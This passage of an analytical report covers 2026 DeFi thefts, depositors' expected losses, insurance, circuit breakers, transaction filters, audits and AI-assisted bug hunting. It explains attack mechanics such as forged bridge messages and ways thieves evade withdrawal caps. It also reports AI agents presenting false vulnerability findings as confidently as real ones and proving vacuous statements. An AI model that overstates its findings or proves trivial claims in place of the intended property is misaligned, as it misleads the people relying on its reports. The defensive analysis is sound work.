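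Estimates for earlier years disagree far more. A researcher at the trading protocol Curve found that the share of code flaws fell from 37% to under 5% by 2024. For the same year, the security firm Cyvers attributed 19% of stolen funds to contract flaws and 81% to access control failures, according to crypto.news' *Ethereum accounted for over 50% of $2.3b lost to hacks and exploits*. Immunefi put the share for 2025 at 89%, but the rise comes mostly from its exclusion of centralized exchanges, and with them the $1.5 billion Bybit theft, rather than from worse code. Adding back its figure of more than $1.8 billion for exchanges and other custodians lowers the share to about a quarter.

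Immunefi's measure is better for a DeFi depositor, since a theft from Bybit is not evidence about the safety of Aave. It also weakens the claim that code had stopped mattering, because nearly all the money stolen from DeFi protocols in 2025 was taken through flaws in their logic. Immunefi has a financial interest in such flaws, since it earns money from rewards for finding them, but the figure fits poorly with its report's main message that DeFi is getting safer.

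Thefts are also hard to classify. The Kelp theft combined a deceived developer, altered servers and a bridge that relied on a single verifier, so an analyst could reasonably file it under social engineering, compromised servers, bad configuration or bridge failure. Immunefi treats it as a bridge failure. CertiK appears to have counted it as a wallet compromise, although no one stole a key to Kelp's wallet, because its April total only adds up that way and it listed just $2.8 million that month as bridge-related. Ryan Rugg, who runs digital assets for a division of Citi, described the theft more clearly than any of these labels do, telling PYMNTS that the thieves had succeeded by "convincing the vault the thief was actually the owner".

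Even a single firm can change how it classifies losses. CertiK's half-year report puts wallet compromise at $444.5 million for all six months, which is less than its earlier figure for April alone. That total is also less than the combined losses from Drift and Kelp, which the report names as the main causes of that category, so CertiK must have moved at least part of one of them to another category. In October, when thieves robbed the exchange Binance through an engineer's laptop, CertiK's *Security Dashboard* (2026) evidently counted the theft as an "exploit", since no other category that month was large enough to include it. OpenZeppelin's announcement, conversely, lists flaws in code that teams released between audits among the off-chain attacks.

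However, neither of the large April thefts can reasonably be called a code flaw, so Aráoz's critics had a point about his original wording. He replied that he had never meant contract code alone, but also risk settings, the design of protocol incentives, and operational security. He wrote that agents were superhuman at finding "those vulns too". By this stage he and Zeller largely agreed about what had gone wrong in DeFi, but they disagreed about whether AI was any good at finding those weaknesses.

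Aráoz was half right about that. Some operational weaknesses, such as Kelp's single verifier, are visible on the blockchain, and a machine can search for them. StablR, which issues dollar- and euro-linked tokens, had another such weakness because it required only one of three keys to approve new tokens. The weekend before Aráoz's post, a thief got hold of one key, removed the legitimate administrators, created about $13.5 million in unbacked tokens and sold them for 1,115 ether. An AI agent could have found the one-of-three rule in seconds, but it would still have needed a key, and none of the published tests had measured whether agents could steal keys or deceive the people who hold them.

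Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, warned of a double threat from AI tools and social engineering. His warning fits the events of April better than an account based on code alone, since deception made both large thefts possible.

Some summaries went much further than Aráoz. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Cause Massive Losses in DeFi Sector* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the entire $1.1 billion in losses to AI-powered tools. Investigators had only suspected AI in the two largest cases, and nobody had shown that it played a part in most of the others.

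### What a depositor could expect to lose

Whatever causes the losses, depositors want to know whether the interest is worth the risk. PYMNTS, citing a CoinDesk report based on DefiLlama's data, put losses at more than $1.1 billion in the year to late May. Estimates of total deposits ranged from about $130 billion to $170 billion, so the sector lost between 0.65% and 0.85% of them. Christopher reported that vaults on Morpho, a large lending protocol, were paying 2 to 4%. At 3%, a $10,000 deposit would earn about $300, against an average loss of about $75.

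By that calculation, Aráoz's advice looks excessive. The year's thefts would have had to be roughly three to five times larger to cancel out the average depositor's interest. But a depositor could also earn interest elsewhere. If an insured bank account pays 3%, a DeFi vault paying the same rate offers nothing extra for the risk and leaves the depositor $75 a year worse off. The vault would have to pay nearly 4% for the depositor to break even.

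The average also describes almost no individual depositor. Most lost nothing that year, while Drift's customers lost most of what they had there and had recovered about a cent on the dollar by autumn. Suppose every loss is total and each protocol has a 0.75% chance of failing each year. Someone who keeps all their savings in one protocol for ten years then has about a 7% chance of losing everything. Spreading the same savings over ten protocols for one year carries about the same chance of a loss, but a failure would take only a tenth of the money. At 3% interest, earning that tenth back would take more than three years.

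Spreading deposits is therefore good advice, but composability makes it less effective than the calculation suggests. Until 18 April, a depositor with money in both Kelp and Aave would have thought of them as separate risks. The chance of a loss also varies between protocols. A large lender that specialists have examined for years is probably safer than average, and a new protocol offering high yields is probably much more dangerous. Immunefi's ratio for protocols on Ethereum in 2025 was about 0.42%, well below the figure for the year to May 2026.

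The choice of dates also matters. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026) lists a $223 million theft from the exchange Cetus on 22 May 2025. A twelve-month count ending on 27 May 2026 misses it by days, and including it would raise the year's losses to about $1.3 billion. Thieves had taken about $44 million in May 2026 by the time of Aráoz's post. DeFi would lose less than 0.4% of its deposits a year if every month were like that, but nearly 5% if every month were like April, which is more than the vaults were paying.

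The absence of another hack as large as Drift or Kelp explains that 93% drop from April better than greater vigilance among users and teams, which SolanaFloor's *All of DeFi is Unsafe* (2026) credits. Without those two hacks, April's losses were about $56 million, not much more than May's. The Block counted 27 exploits in April and 25 in May, with several days of May still to go.

These rates can't settle the argument with Aráoz, because they measure past losses and he was making a prediction. If AI was about to make attacks far more common, last year's losses would be a poor guide to next year's. A depositor who found the prediction even moderately plausible had a good reason to leave, since a year's lost interest was only 3% of the deposit and staying too long could mean losing all of it.

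Moving cryptoassets out of DeFi doesn't make them safe, though. The largest theft of 2026 hit Binance, a centralized exchange and the kind of place a nervous depositor might well have moved to. The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026) put the loss at about $6.3 billion. Binance promised to cover it from an insurance fund and its own money, which is more than most DeFi protocols can offer, but it also suspended withdrawals.

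### What insurance covered

People usually buy insurance against rare, ruinous losses. At the year's average loss rate, a fair premium on a $10,000 deposit would be about $75, leaving most of the $300 in interest. The actual price has to be higher because the insurer must also cover its costs and hold enough capital to survive a bad month.

Few depositors seem to have bought cover, which Christopher blames on narrow policies, high premiums and the trouble of buying it. He reports that Nexus Mutual, the longest-running DeFi insurer, had paid $18.6 million in claims in its entire history, which is less than 2% of the $1.1 billion that DeFi lost in a year. Christopher compares the payouts with the $3.4 billion that the whole crypto industry lost to hacks in 2025, but nearly half of that was the Bybit theft, which a DeFi depositor had no need to insure against.

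Newer products try to make cover easier to buy. OpenCover's Covered Vaults deduct the premium from the interest, so depositors never get a separate bill. Depositors still need to know what the policy covers, though. A policy limited to code flaws would not have covered the losses at Drift, where every transaction had valid signatures. The market's small size is a harder problem. It could cover only a few hundred million dollars in total, so if all depositors had tried to insure themselves, most could not have done so.

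### The fall in deposits

DeFi's TVL fell 14%, from about $172 billion in mid-April to $148 billion in late May. The Block and CryptoSlate treated this as a sign of lost confidence. These totals are higher than Bloomberg's $130 billion, so the percentage is more useful than the level. Aráoz's post can't have caused the fall, which had already happened.

Some of the decline was a reaction to the Kelp theft. According to Immunefi, $13 billion left DeFi within 48 hours, more than half of the total decline. Aave's pools were running out of money to pay depositors, which gave them an urgent reason to leave whatever they thought about AI.

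Falling prices account for part of the rest. TVL is measured in dollars, so it drops when cryptoassets get cheaper, even if nobody withdraws anything. If half of all deposits are in ether and ether loses 10% of its value, TVL falls by 5%. CryptoSlate noted that the market was weak at the time, with bitcoin down to nearly $72,000. Double counting also exaggerates the movement, since a deposit counted twice in the total can be subtracted twice when it is withdrawn.

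CryptoSlate counted five consecutive weeks of outflows, which are harder to explain by the first panic alone. Some depositors had evidently reached Aráoz's conclusion before he published it, though probably because of what had happened at Aave rather than what coding agents might do next.

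## April to November 2026: defences that slow or block transactions

Richard Liu hoped for protocols that a single stolen key or coding error could not empty, which is roughly the purpose of a circuit breaker. A circuit breaker slows or pauses transactions when they pass a set limit, and a rate limit is one common kind. It limits what a thief can take before someone reacts, though it doesn't repair a flaw or protect a key. Reactions were slow in April. Thieves emptied the Drift exchange in about twelve minutes, and Drift paused it two hours later.

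OpenZeppelin's *lessons from kelpdao hack* suggests asking how much damage could follow if any one of a protocol's outside systems were compromised. At Kelp, the bridge could lose nearly everything. Hypernative's *Valid Signatures, Invalid Outcomes* (2026) points out that the bridge had no limit on a single transfer or on a day's total. Only about 49 rsETH existed on Unichain when the forged message claimed that someone had destroyed 116,500 there. Checking that claim from Ethereum would have required a second source of data, but capping transfer sizes would not have. Hypernative sells this kind of protection, but the facts of this case support its point.

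### What teams announced after the Kelp theft

The headline of BeInCrypto's *BitGo, Polygon Among Industry Giants Pushing Rate Limits* (2026) is misleading, because the companies it names did not announce rate limits. BitGo, a custodian behind the bitcoin-backed token Wrapped Bitcoin, and its partner BiT Global Trust took down the token's LayerZero verifiers, without which nobody can move it by that route. Katana, a blockchain network built for DeFi, paused a bridge route that needed two of three LayerZero verifiers to agree, but left open another that relies on mathematical proofs instead of signatures. Polygon imposed no limits and said only that its systems were unaffected.

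BitGo and Katana ordered their shutdowns manually, and both took effect at once. They were sensible precautions on a day when few people knew how the forged message had got through. But a shutdown prompted by news of a theft elsewhere can't protect the first victim.

Ethena, which issues a dollar-linked token, already had automatic limits. Guy Young, an Ethena contributor, said no verifier could approve more than $10 million of transfers per hour, and the contract that creates new tokens could issue at most $10 million per block. Young claimed that the hourly limit would have prevented the Kelp theft, and that the block limit would have prevented a March theft from Resolv, another issuer.

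Young's claim about Kelp is nearly right. The forged message would have exceeded the limit and failed. The thieves could have sent smaller ones, but even if Kelp had taken an hour to notice, they would have got $10 million to $20 million rather than $292 million. The block limit is much weaker, because it stops one enormous theft in a single transaction but not a series of smaller ones. Ethereum adds a block every twelve seconds, so a thief who kept going could create $50 million of tokens in a minute and $3 billion in an hour.

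In the Bloomberg article of 15 May, Yuan Han Li, a partner at the venture capital firm Blockchain Capital, called for wider use of circuit breakers that pause or limit transactions above a threshold. The Miami Herald text of the article also reports that Jupiter, a trading venue on Solana, already had a similar tool and was extending it, according to its co-founder Siong Ong. It doesn't say what Jupiter's tool limits or who can trigger it.

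Flying Tulip is a project that combines trading, lending and insurance. Sherlock's *Flying Tulip* includes the team's answers to auditors, which describe a finished breaker that limits how much of each token can leave the contracts investing customers' deposits. The limits work automatically and are meant to stop anyone from withdrawing everything at once. The team added the breaker late in development, after earlier audits. To keep the change small, it did not apply the breaker to the function that pays out the project's own token. It asked the auditors to check that function for problems and said it could extend the breaker later if they found any.

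### Caps on withdrawals

Flying Tulip based its breaker loosely on ERC-7265, a 2023 Ethereum request for comment (ERC) that proposed a standard circuit breaker for Ethereum applications. According to Blockworks' *DeFi ‘circuit breaker’ could drastically reduce hacks and thefts* (2023), Meir Bank and Philippe Dumonet began the work at a hackathon in Tokyo, drawing on limits that the lending application Umee had built. Their breaker would delay or refuse withdrawals once outflows passed a threshold that each application's team chose. They had studied normal use of DeFi applications and found that a protocol rarely loses 25% of its assets suddenly unless someone is robbing it.

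In April 2026 that rule would have worked for Kelp's bridge, which lost 99.8% of its rsETH in one transaction, but it would have worked badly at Aave. The Kelp thieves borrowed about $193 million from Aave, only 0.7% of its TVL, while depositors' withdrawals afterwards helped to reduce TVL by a third in two days. A protocol-wide threshold of 25% could have allowed the thieves' loans and then blocked the depositors' withdrawals. A large lender needs a separate, much lower limit for each asset.

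Some exchanges use lower limits. dYdX's *Withdrawal Limits* says customers of this derivatives exchange can together withdraw at most 1% of TVL or $1 million per hour, and 10% of TVL or $10 million per day, whichever is larger in each case. With $200 million on deposit, they could withdraw $2 million in an hour and $20 million in a day. The exchange also halts all withdrawals for 50 blocks in certain emergencies, such as when an account owes more than it holds. The limits apply automatically, but a governance vote can change them.

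The fixed minimums make such a rule less useful to small protocols. A protocol with $10 million could lose all of it in ten hours without exceeding either limit. Lower minimums would protect it better, but then a few large customers leaving on the same day could trigger the breaker.

How well a cap limits losses depends on how quickly the team responds. According to Perpl's *Withdrawal Rate Limiter*, the documentation for another exchange with an hourly cap, operators should have about 60 minutes to spot a theft and freeze the thief before the loss becomes serious. Kelp's team took 46 minutes to pause its contracts, according to Blockaid's *How a Single LayerZero DVN Compromise Drained $292M from KelpDAO*. Drift took 146 minutes, so an hour would not have been enough.

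### Limits on new collateral

The day after the Kelp theft, Keone Hon, chief executive of the blockchain company Monad, proposed limiting how fast lenders accept collateral. Lenders such as Aave already set a supply cap, which limits the total amount of each asset that depositors can put in, but a thief can fill all the remaining room at once.

OneKey's *Monad Co-founder* (2026) illustrates the proposal with an asset that has a supply cap of $300 million, of which depositors have supplied $100 million. Under the usual rules, someone could add the other $200 million in a single transaction. Under Hon's rule, the total could rise only to $110 million over the next ten minutes, then gradually toward the full cap. If the new collateral turned out to be stolen or worthless, the lender would have time to freeze the asset before accepting much of it.

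Hon estimated that such a limit would have saved rsETH depositors $200 million, which looks high for the limit in the example. Aave froze rsETH about 85 minutes after the theft. If the limit had risen by $10 million every ten minutes, the thieves could have deposited about $90 million by then. If they had borrowed the same share of their deposits as they actually did, they would have got about $79 million instead of $193 million. Aave would have saved about $114 million, which is still a lot for a simple rule. Saving $200 million would have required a tighter limit or a much faster freeze. The thieves could also have used several lenders at once, since each would have its own limit.

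Hon cited the Resolv theft, in which a thief created an unlimited supply of tokens but got away with only $24 million because there were few places to exchange them. Hon wanted lenders to deliberately limit how much a thief could take. Hon argued that a high supply cap should count as a liability, though issuers tend to see it as a mark of an asset's standing.

A limit on deposits can also hurt honest borrowers. When prices fall, a borrower may need to add collateral within minutes to avoid losing what they have already deposited, and can't if others have used up the limit. OneKey lists an alternative that avoids this problem by accepting deposits immediately but making people wait before borrowing against them. During the wait, a lender could still let the new collateral protect an existing loan. That exception would not have helped the thieves at Aave, because they needed new loans.

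### Klas's layered design

In July, *Circuit Breakers Can Break What They Protect* (Klas, 2026) gave the most detailed account of how these parts should fit together, describing a system for Kai, a protocol on the Sui blockchain. Krešimir Klas thinks a circuit breaker on its own can easily do more harm than good. A cap low enough to stop a thief also stops honest users, and raising it enough to let those users through lets a thief take a lot. He thinks other layers of defence make a low cap tolerable.

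The first defence is the contract's own code, which calculates sensitive amounts itself instead of accepting a figure from the user, and rejects any transaction that breaks a rule. But these checks cover only one transaction at a time, and the people who wrote them may have made the same mistakes there as elsewhere in the code. A rate limit therefore caps how much money can leave within a given period, whatever the cause.

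Klas would still accept a withdrawal that exceeds the cap. The user's position closes in full, so they are no longer exposed to falling prices, but the excess cash goes into escrow. The user gets a claim ticket that pays out as the allowance refills. If the team finds that a theft was in progress, it can cancel the thief's tickets and keep the money. Hyperion's *asset withdrawl rate limits* describes a simpler version called the Fridge, which holds withdrawals above a limit for 24 hours by default.

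Meanwhile, a computer outside the blockchain rebuilds the protocol's entire state about four times a second and checks it. Some checks are exact, such as whether the shares a vault has issued match the assets behind them. Any mismatch proves that something is wrong. Other checks need judgment, because bad debt that appears within minutes looks like an attack, while the same amount building up over several days is probably caused by the market. If a check fails, the computer pauses the affected part of the protocol, using a key that can do nothing else. People make the irreversible decisions, such as canceling tickets.

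Automatic pauses have been used in a real attack. Hypernative's *Every Security Vendor Makes Promises. We Have Receipts* says that its controls froze one family of Balancer pools during the theft of November 2025 and saved $19.3 million. The thief still took far more than that, and an automatic pause cannot protect a pool that nobody can pause. Klas reports no real attack on the Kai system. His team tested it by deliberately adding flaws to copies of the contracts and checking that the pause stopped the resulting theft. That is a reasonable test of the pause mechanism, but the team knew what kind of theft to expect.

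### One attack, with numbers

Klas gives an example without dollar figures, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose a vault holds $100 million and lets at most $2 million leave per hour. A thief exploits a flaw to create enough unbacked shares to claim the whole vault.

The thief starts redeeming the shares. Every transaction looks valid, so the contract accepts it. The thief receives the first $2 million in cash, but gets tickets for later redemptions. Within seconds the outside computer finds more shares than assets and pauses the vault. The team cancels the thief's tickets, repairs the flaw and reopens the vault. The vault has lost $2 million, or 2% of its assets, and an honest depositor who was withdrawing at the same time has had to wait for the cash.

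The loss stays small because the pause comes quickly. If the allowance is full when the theft begins and refills steadily, the most a thief can take is

*C* × (1 + *T* / *W*)

where *C* is the cap, *W* is the period it covers and *T* is the time from the start of the theft to the pause. For this vault, *C* is $2 million and *W* is one hour:

| Time until the pause | Most the thief can take |
|---|---|
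| 10 seconds | $2.0 million |
| 46 minutes, as at Kelp | $3.5 million |
| 146 minutes, as at Drift | $6.9 million |
| 24 hours | $50 million |

The vault would be empty after 49 hours. With a competent team on call, the cap prevents most of the loss, and automation saves only another $1.5 million compared with a response as fast as Kelp's. The greater benefit of automation is that honest users wait less for their money, because the period can be much shorter than an hour if a pause reliably comes within seconds.

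If the allowance resets on the hour instead of refilling steadily, a thief who starts one minute before the hour can take $4 million in two minutes. Klas also warns against setting the cap as a share of current TVL, as dYdX and Perpl do, because an attacker who inflates TVL raises the cap. If the cap were 1% of TVL, an attacker using real money would have to deposit $100 million to raise it by $1 million. But the Drift thieves made a worthless coin look valuable for a few thousand dollars. If a protocol counted such a coin in its TVL, an attacker could raise the cap for little money.

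Another mistake is to count only net outflow, meaning withdrawals minus deposits. A thief could deposit $50 million from one address and steal $52 million through another, producing a net outflow of only $2 million, and still have an apparently legitimate claim to the deposit. Klas would therefore also cap gross outflow, which ignores deposits. Upside's *Circuit Breaker, Pausing, and Liquidity Stress* describes a breaker that allows extra withdrawals after recent deposits, which is convenient for users but gives a thief some of the same opportunity.

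### Blocked liquidations, false alarms and slow thieves

The most serious objection is that a breaker can cause the losses it is meant to prevent. Suppose a borrower owes a lender $10 million, with collateral worth $12 million. As the collateral's price falls, someone would normally liquidate the loan by repaying it and taking the collateral at a discount. If a withdrawal cap stops the collateral from leaving, nobody will repay. Once the price has fallen by 25%, the collateral is worth $9 million and the lender is short by $1 million without any theft. Falling prices affect many borrowers at once, so the cap is most likely to block withdrawals when the most loans need to be liquidated.

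Klas would set limits on liquidations high enough for a crash, or exempt them if the contract itself calculates how much collateral a liquidator receives. An exemption is safe only if that calculation is reliable, because a thief who can feed the contract a false price can make healthy loans look bad and take the collateral without facing a limit. Whether to accept that risk or the risk of a limit blocking liquidations in a crash depends on how much a team trusts its price data.

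Coordination between protocols is harder still. A liquidator usually needs to sell the collateral, and a trading protocol with its own circuit breaker may block the sale. Klas suggests that protocols that trust each other should allow larger flows between themselves and apply the strict limit to money leaving for outside users. This would require shared rate-limiting code, which he admits the sector is not ready for. He also considers competent teams and audited code much more important than shared rate-limiting code.

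False alarms are more common but usually less costly, and they can be deliberate. Zellic's *CircuitBreaker complexity introduces unnecessary attack surfaces*, a finding from an audit of an ERC-7265 breaker, warned that anyone with enough capital could trigger the breaker with a large withdrawal and hold everyone else's funds hostage. When an administrator lifted the limit, that person could withdraw at the same time as everyone else. If that person was a thief, the administrator had no way to recover the locked money.

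Klas's cancellable tickets address the point about recovery, but his gross cap makes the hostage problem worse. Because deposits don't offset withdrawals under a gross cap, someone with enough money can use up the allowance by depositing funds and withdrawing them again. Escrow limits the harm, since other users can still close their positions and only their cash is late, but the delay can still hurt a depositor who needs the cash to make a payment elsewhere.

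Someone also has to decide when an alarm is over. StableUnit's *Circuit Breaker* allows an elected administrator to reset the breaker, and otherwise releases the queued withdrawals automatically after 24 hours. In a serious case, the administrator can require a vote first. If nobody is paying attention, the automatic release prevents a halt from trapping users indefinitely, but it also lets a thief's withdrawal go through.

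A thief who steals slowly may never trigger an alarm. In the example above, stealing $1.5 million an hour would stay under the cap and empty the vault in less than three days. Klas's outside checks would still catch the false shares, because the accounts would not match at any speed of theft. They would not catch a thief who used a customer's stolen key to withdraw that customer's money, because every balance would be correct. Klas accepts this limitation and argues that a loss from one user's account is not a loss for the protocol.

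The cap can also be wrong. Zellic noted that the breaker it examined counted tokens rather than their value, so if a token's price doubled, the same limit let out twice as much money. Zellic also questioned whether a complicated extra contract, checked after every transfer, was worth having, because more code means more places for flaws. Flying Tulip's late addition, which left one function uncovered, is a good example of this problem.

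### Cronje, Egorov and the people with the keys

Andre Cronje, the founder of Flying Tulip, and Michael Egorov, the founder of the trading protocol Curve, disagreed about whether circuit breakers help when people control them. Cronje wanted them because they give a team time to respond. Egorov saw the people who operate them as new weak points that a thief could exploit, and events in April supported both views.

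The Kelp hack supports Cronje's argument better. Kelp's team paused the contracts by hand, and Meir Dolev of Cyvers told BeInCrypto that it was three minutes away from losing another $100 million. That pause saved a third as much as the thieves had already taken. If a rate limit had also held back the first transfer, the team, reacting just as fast, could have saved nearly all of the stolen money too.

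Drift supports Egorov's argument better. The exchange already had circuit breakers, but after tricking two council members, the thieves used their new powers to raise the limits on five markets at once, according to Hypernative, and then withdrew the money. The same people controlled the limits and everything else, so the limits added no protection once those people had been deceived. Hypernative describes a related failure at Hyperbridge, a bridge that was also robbed in April. Its contract had a waiting period in which others could challenge a forged message, but the period was set to zero. The thief created a billion tokens but sold them for only about $237,000.

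Egorov's objection is weakest against a key that can only pause the protocol, and strongest where the same people can loosen a breaker immediately. A thief who stole the pause key in Klas's design could freeze the protocol, perhaps during a crash when liquidations were urgent, but could not withdraw anything. Teams can restrict other powers similarly by letting administrators lower a limit at once but making them wait a day to raise it. Hypernative proposes a compulsory pause in privileged actions after any change of administrators, which would also have delayed Drift's thieves.

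None of this works if administrators can replace the contract that contains the rule, because a thief who deceives them into signing could remove the rule, and with it Cronje's time to respond, before taking any funds. Flying Tulip told Sherlock's auditors that its multisig is fully trusted and can upgrade two of its main contracts. It also said that it uses timelocks in production for changes to roles and investment strategies. This is a good precaution, and it would partly answer Egorov if the same delay applied to upgrades.

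### Phylax and transactions that never settle

A rate limit usually lets the first part of a theft through. The security company Phylax instead tries to stop the whole transaction before it enters a block. Its system, the Credible Layer, is available to every application on Linea, a network built on top of Ethereum. The lending protocol Euler was among the first four users.

An application's developers write rules, called assertions, that describe what must never happen. One rule might be that a pool's value can't fall by more than a set amount in a single transaction. The developers register the rule with the network, where anyone can read it. Before adding a transaction to a block, the network's software runs it and checks the rules of every application it touches. If the transaction breaks a rule, the software leaves it out of the block, so the thief gets nothing.

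Developers can write these rules without predicting how a thief will get in. *Credible Blocks*, a technical description of the system, gives the example of a rule against upgrading a contract in the middle of the night. That rule works the same way whether the thief has found a flaw or stolen a key. Developers also don't have to change the contract, which makes this one of the few defenses available for old contracts that nobody can alter. But someone still has to write a good rule, and a rule that is too strict blocks honest users, just as a low cap does.

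The checks are fast enough to be practical. In an early test with 1,900 transactions, 599 of which broke a rule, they added about 50 milliseconds to the time to build a block. When the software removes a transaction, it has to rerun all the later ones, because their results may have changed.

Phylax also had a small success in 2026. A badly configured application on Linea had left users' wallets open to anyone who tried to take their tokens. By Phylax's count, the system rejected about 4,000 attempts to drain them, worth more than $1.5 million in total, but the confirmed losses it prevented came to $44,653. The larger figure presumably counts repeated attempts on the same money. The smaller figure is still useful evidence because it comes from live attacks rather than a test.

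The system works only if whoever assembles the blocks enforces the rules. On many networks, such as Linea, a single system called a sequencer puts transactions in order, so they can all be checked in one place. On Ethereum itself, specialized companies called block builders compete to assemble blocks, and a thief needs only one that does not check. *Credible Blocks* proposes having builders promise to enforce the rules and fining those that break the promise, but this does not protect against builders who never join. Kelp's escrow was on Ethereum, so enforcement of a rule there would have depended on which builder received the thieves' transaction.

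In November, critics objected that the system would increase censorship and give block builders more power. Ethereum's developers were already worried about builders, and in March Unchained's *Vitalik Pushes to Rein In Builder Power Ahead of Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade* reported on Vitalik Buterin's effort to reduce builders' dominance. If applications relied on builders for security, depositors would have a reason to prefer the large builders that offered it, and smaller ones would find it harder to compete.

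Phylax's design includes some protection against censorship. Each application chooses its own rules, the rules are public, and they affect only transactions that touch that application, so a builder enforcing them is not deciding for itself whose payments to refuse. But builders can already leave out transactions they dislike, and a system for rejecting transactions by rule would make it easier for a government to demand rules of its own. The fines could also lead builders to reject honest transactions when in doubt, because *Credible Blocks* describes a penalty for including a transaction that breaks a rule but none for leaving out an honest one.

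Blocking transactions works best on a network with only one sequencer, because a thief can't go around it. The risk of censorship is also greatest there, because an honest user whose transaction the sequencer wrongly rejects has no other way to submit it. On Ethereum, if one builder wrongly rejects a transaction, another may accept it.

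## April to November 2026: defences for code, keys and collateral

Circuit breakers and transaction filters limit losses once an attack has begun. Protocol teams also tried to reduce the weaknesses attackers could exploit. They searched their own code for flaws more often, changed how people approve transactions and how bridges check messages, and began examining the assets they accept as collateral more closely. Work on code got most of the attention, although it would not have stopped either of the large April thefts.

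### From one audit to continuous review

An audit covers a protocol's code as it was when auditors read it. Developers then change the code, and even a contract untouched since 2023 may be less safe than it was because attackers have better tools. Deddy Lavid, who runs the security firm Cyvers, told CryptoSlate in May that audits at a single point in time were no longer enough for protocols holding large pools of users' money. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs made a similar point in July about relying on one audit at launch.

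The audit firm OtterSec reviewed the rebuilt Drift exchange, which reopened under the name Velocity, and reported 154 findings, none of them critical. Velocity published the audit on 17 September and said it had dealt with all the high-severity findings. Ten weeks later, according to CoinInsider's *Velocity Restores Solana Derivatives Trading After Fixing Insurance Fund Bug*, its developers found a defect that let someone draw on the exchange's insurance fund beyond the intended limits. (The fund covers losses when a trader's collateral runs out.) Velocity suspended trading, fixed the defect and reopened the next day. It said no users had lost money, but did not say whether anyone had taken money from the fund. The defect may have been in the code that OtterSec reviewed or been introduced later, and either would be a reason to keep checking the code after an audit.

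In OpenZeppelin's version of continuous review, specialists follow a project as it develops and check its settings and outside connections as well as its contracts. The firm sells this service, but it is right that ordinary audits don't usually cover how a team configures a bridge, or what happens if someone breaks into a server the bridge relies on. A reviewer who came back after Kelp cut its verifiers from two to one could have questioned the change.

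*The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the protocol security team at the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, runs many AI agents in parallel to look for flaws in software that the network depends on. Some agents write specific claims about a piece of code that might be false, such as that the program never trusts a certain field without checking it. Others take one claim each and try to disprove it. Another group reviews what the team has accepted and rejected, and writes new claims to cover the gaps. Separate agents then recheck every result and remove duplicates, and a person decides which flaws are real.

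A suspected flaw doesn't count until the agent has built a test that triggers it in the real software and runs for someone else. Agents often build tests that only appear to meet this standard. Some crash only a developer's version of the program, not the released one. Others start from a value that no attacker could supply, because the software would have rejected it earlier. The agents describe these false findings as confidently as real flaws. The team did find real flaws, including one that let a remote attacker crash networking software used by Ethereum's nodes, but it spent much more of its effort sorting the results than finding them.

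Almost none of the flaws that agents reported in mature, heavily audited code survived the checks. That is mildly good news for the largest DeFi protocols, whose defenders had said in May that their contracts were in decent shape. But agents working alone were poor at finding flaws that need a sequence of steps, each valid on its own. Baxevanis calls these the most expensive bugs there are. Price manipulation is one example, since buying a token, depositing it as collateral and borrowing against it are all ordinary transactions. The Foundation's team has agents suggest promising sequences and uses a conventional testing program to run them. A protocol that replaced its testers with agents would miss some of these bugs.

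### What a proof covers

Testing shows how code behaves on the inputs someone tried. Formal verification proves that it satisfies a written specification on every input. Suppose a token contract has a function for sending coins. One property its developers would want is:

*For every sender, recipient and amount, the total number of coins is the same after the transfer as before.*

Suppose the function reads both balances, writes the sender's new balance and then writes the recipient's. Alice has 100 coins and Bob has 50. If she sends him 40, they end up with 60 and 90, and the total is still 150. The developers could run this test with thousands of amounts and never see a problem. But if Alice sends 40 coins to herself, the function reads her balance as 100 both times. It writes 60 as the sender's balance and then overwrites it with 140 as the recipient's. Alice has created 40 coins, and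 she can repeat the transfer to create more.

An attempt to prove the property would fail on this case. Once the developers had fixed the function, the proof would hold for every transfer and, since no transfer could change the total, for any series of transfers. Proofs are therefore a good complement to agents that handle long sequences poorly.

The property doesn't restrict who may send the coins, though. If the function let Bob transfer Alice's coins to himself, the total would not change and the proof would still succeed. The developers would also need to prove that nobody's balance can fall without that person's approval. Even proving a long list of such properties would not have prevented the Kelp theft. Kelp's contract released rsETH only when the chosen verifier had signed a message, and a proof of that would have remained true throughout the theft. Likewise, a proof that only Drift's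 administrators could change its withdrawal limits would have been correct but would not have stopped the hack.

Runtime Verification would therefore widen the specification to include everything a system trusts. Its method, formal modeling, involves listing each outside party and working out what would follow if that party were dishonest. Modeling Kelp this way would have shown that one compromised verifier could release everything in the bridge contract. The team could then have weighed that potential loss against the drawbacks of adding another verifier or limiting transfers. This analysis would have been well worth doing, although a careful engineer could have done it by hand for a bridge with a single verifier.

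Vitalik Buterin wants to use AI to help verify Ethereum's software. Proofs have been rare mainly because they take experts so long to write, and AI could reduce that work. Nobody has to trust the AI, since an ordinary program can check each step of the proof. People still have to read the statement it proved, because the Ethereum Foundation's agents have produced proofs of statements that were true whatever the code did, or that were weaker than the property the team had in mind. An agent might prove, for instance, that transfers of zero coins leave the total unchanged. Some proofs also cover only a model of the code, and developers assume that the deployed version matches it.

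If Buterin's plan succeeds, it will make the infrastructure DeFi runs on more secure. Each protocol will still need its own specification, and someone will have to identify the right properties to include.

### More bug reports, and more real ones

Bug bounty platforms pass independent researchers' reports to the teams whose code the researchers examined, so the platforms received AI's output early. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) says that the crypto platform HackenProof received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times the number in December 2025. Immunefi received 136% more submissions in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Several platforms date the surge to February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

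Much of the rise in reports was rubbish, so the number of confirmed flaws is a better measure. Immunefi confirmed 46 critical flaws in October 2026, up from 11 in October 2025. That is about a fourfold increase, while submissions somewhat more than doubled, which suggests that AI was helping researchers find serious problems as well as write more reports.

But these are small numbers from single months, and a platform that takes on more clients will confirm more flaws even if nobody's code has changed. The count also doesn't show how many flaws remain. Forty-six would be most of the critical flaws if DeFi had 60 in October, but less than 1% if it had 6,000. The figure shows only that the code's owners learned of 46 critical flaws and could fix them. Immunefi also has a commercial interest in publicising the figure, because it sells protection against such flaws.

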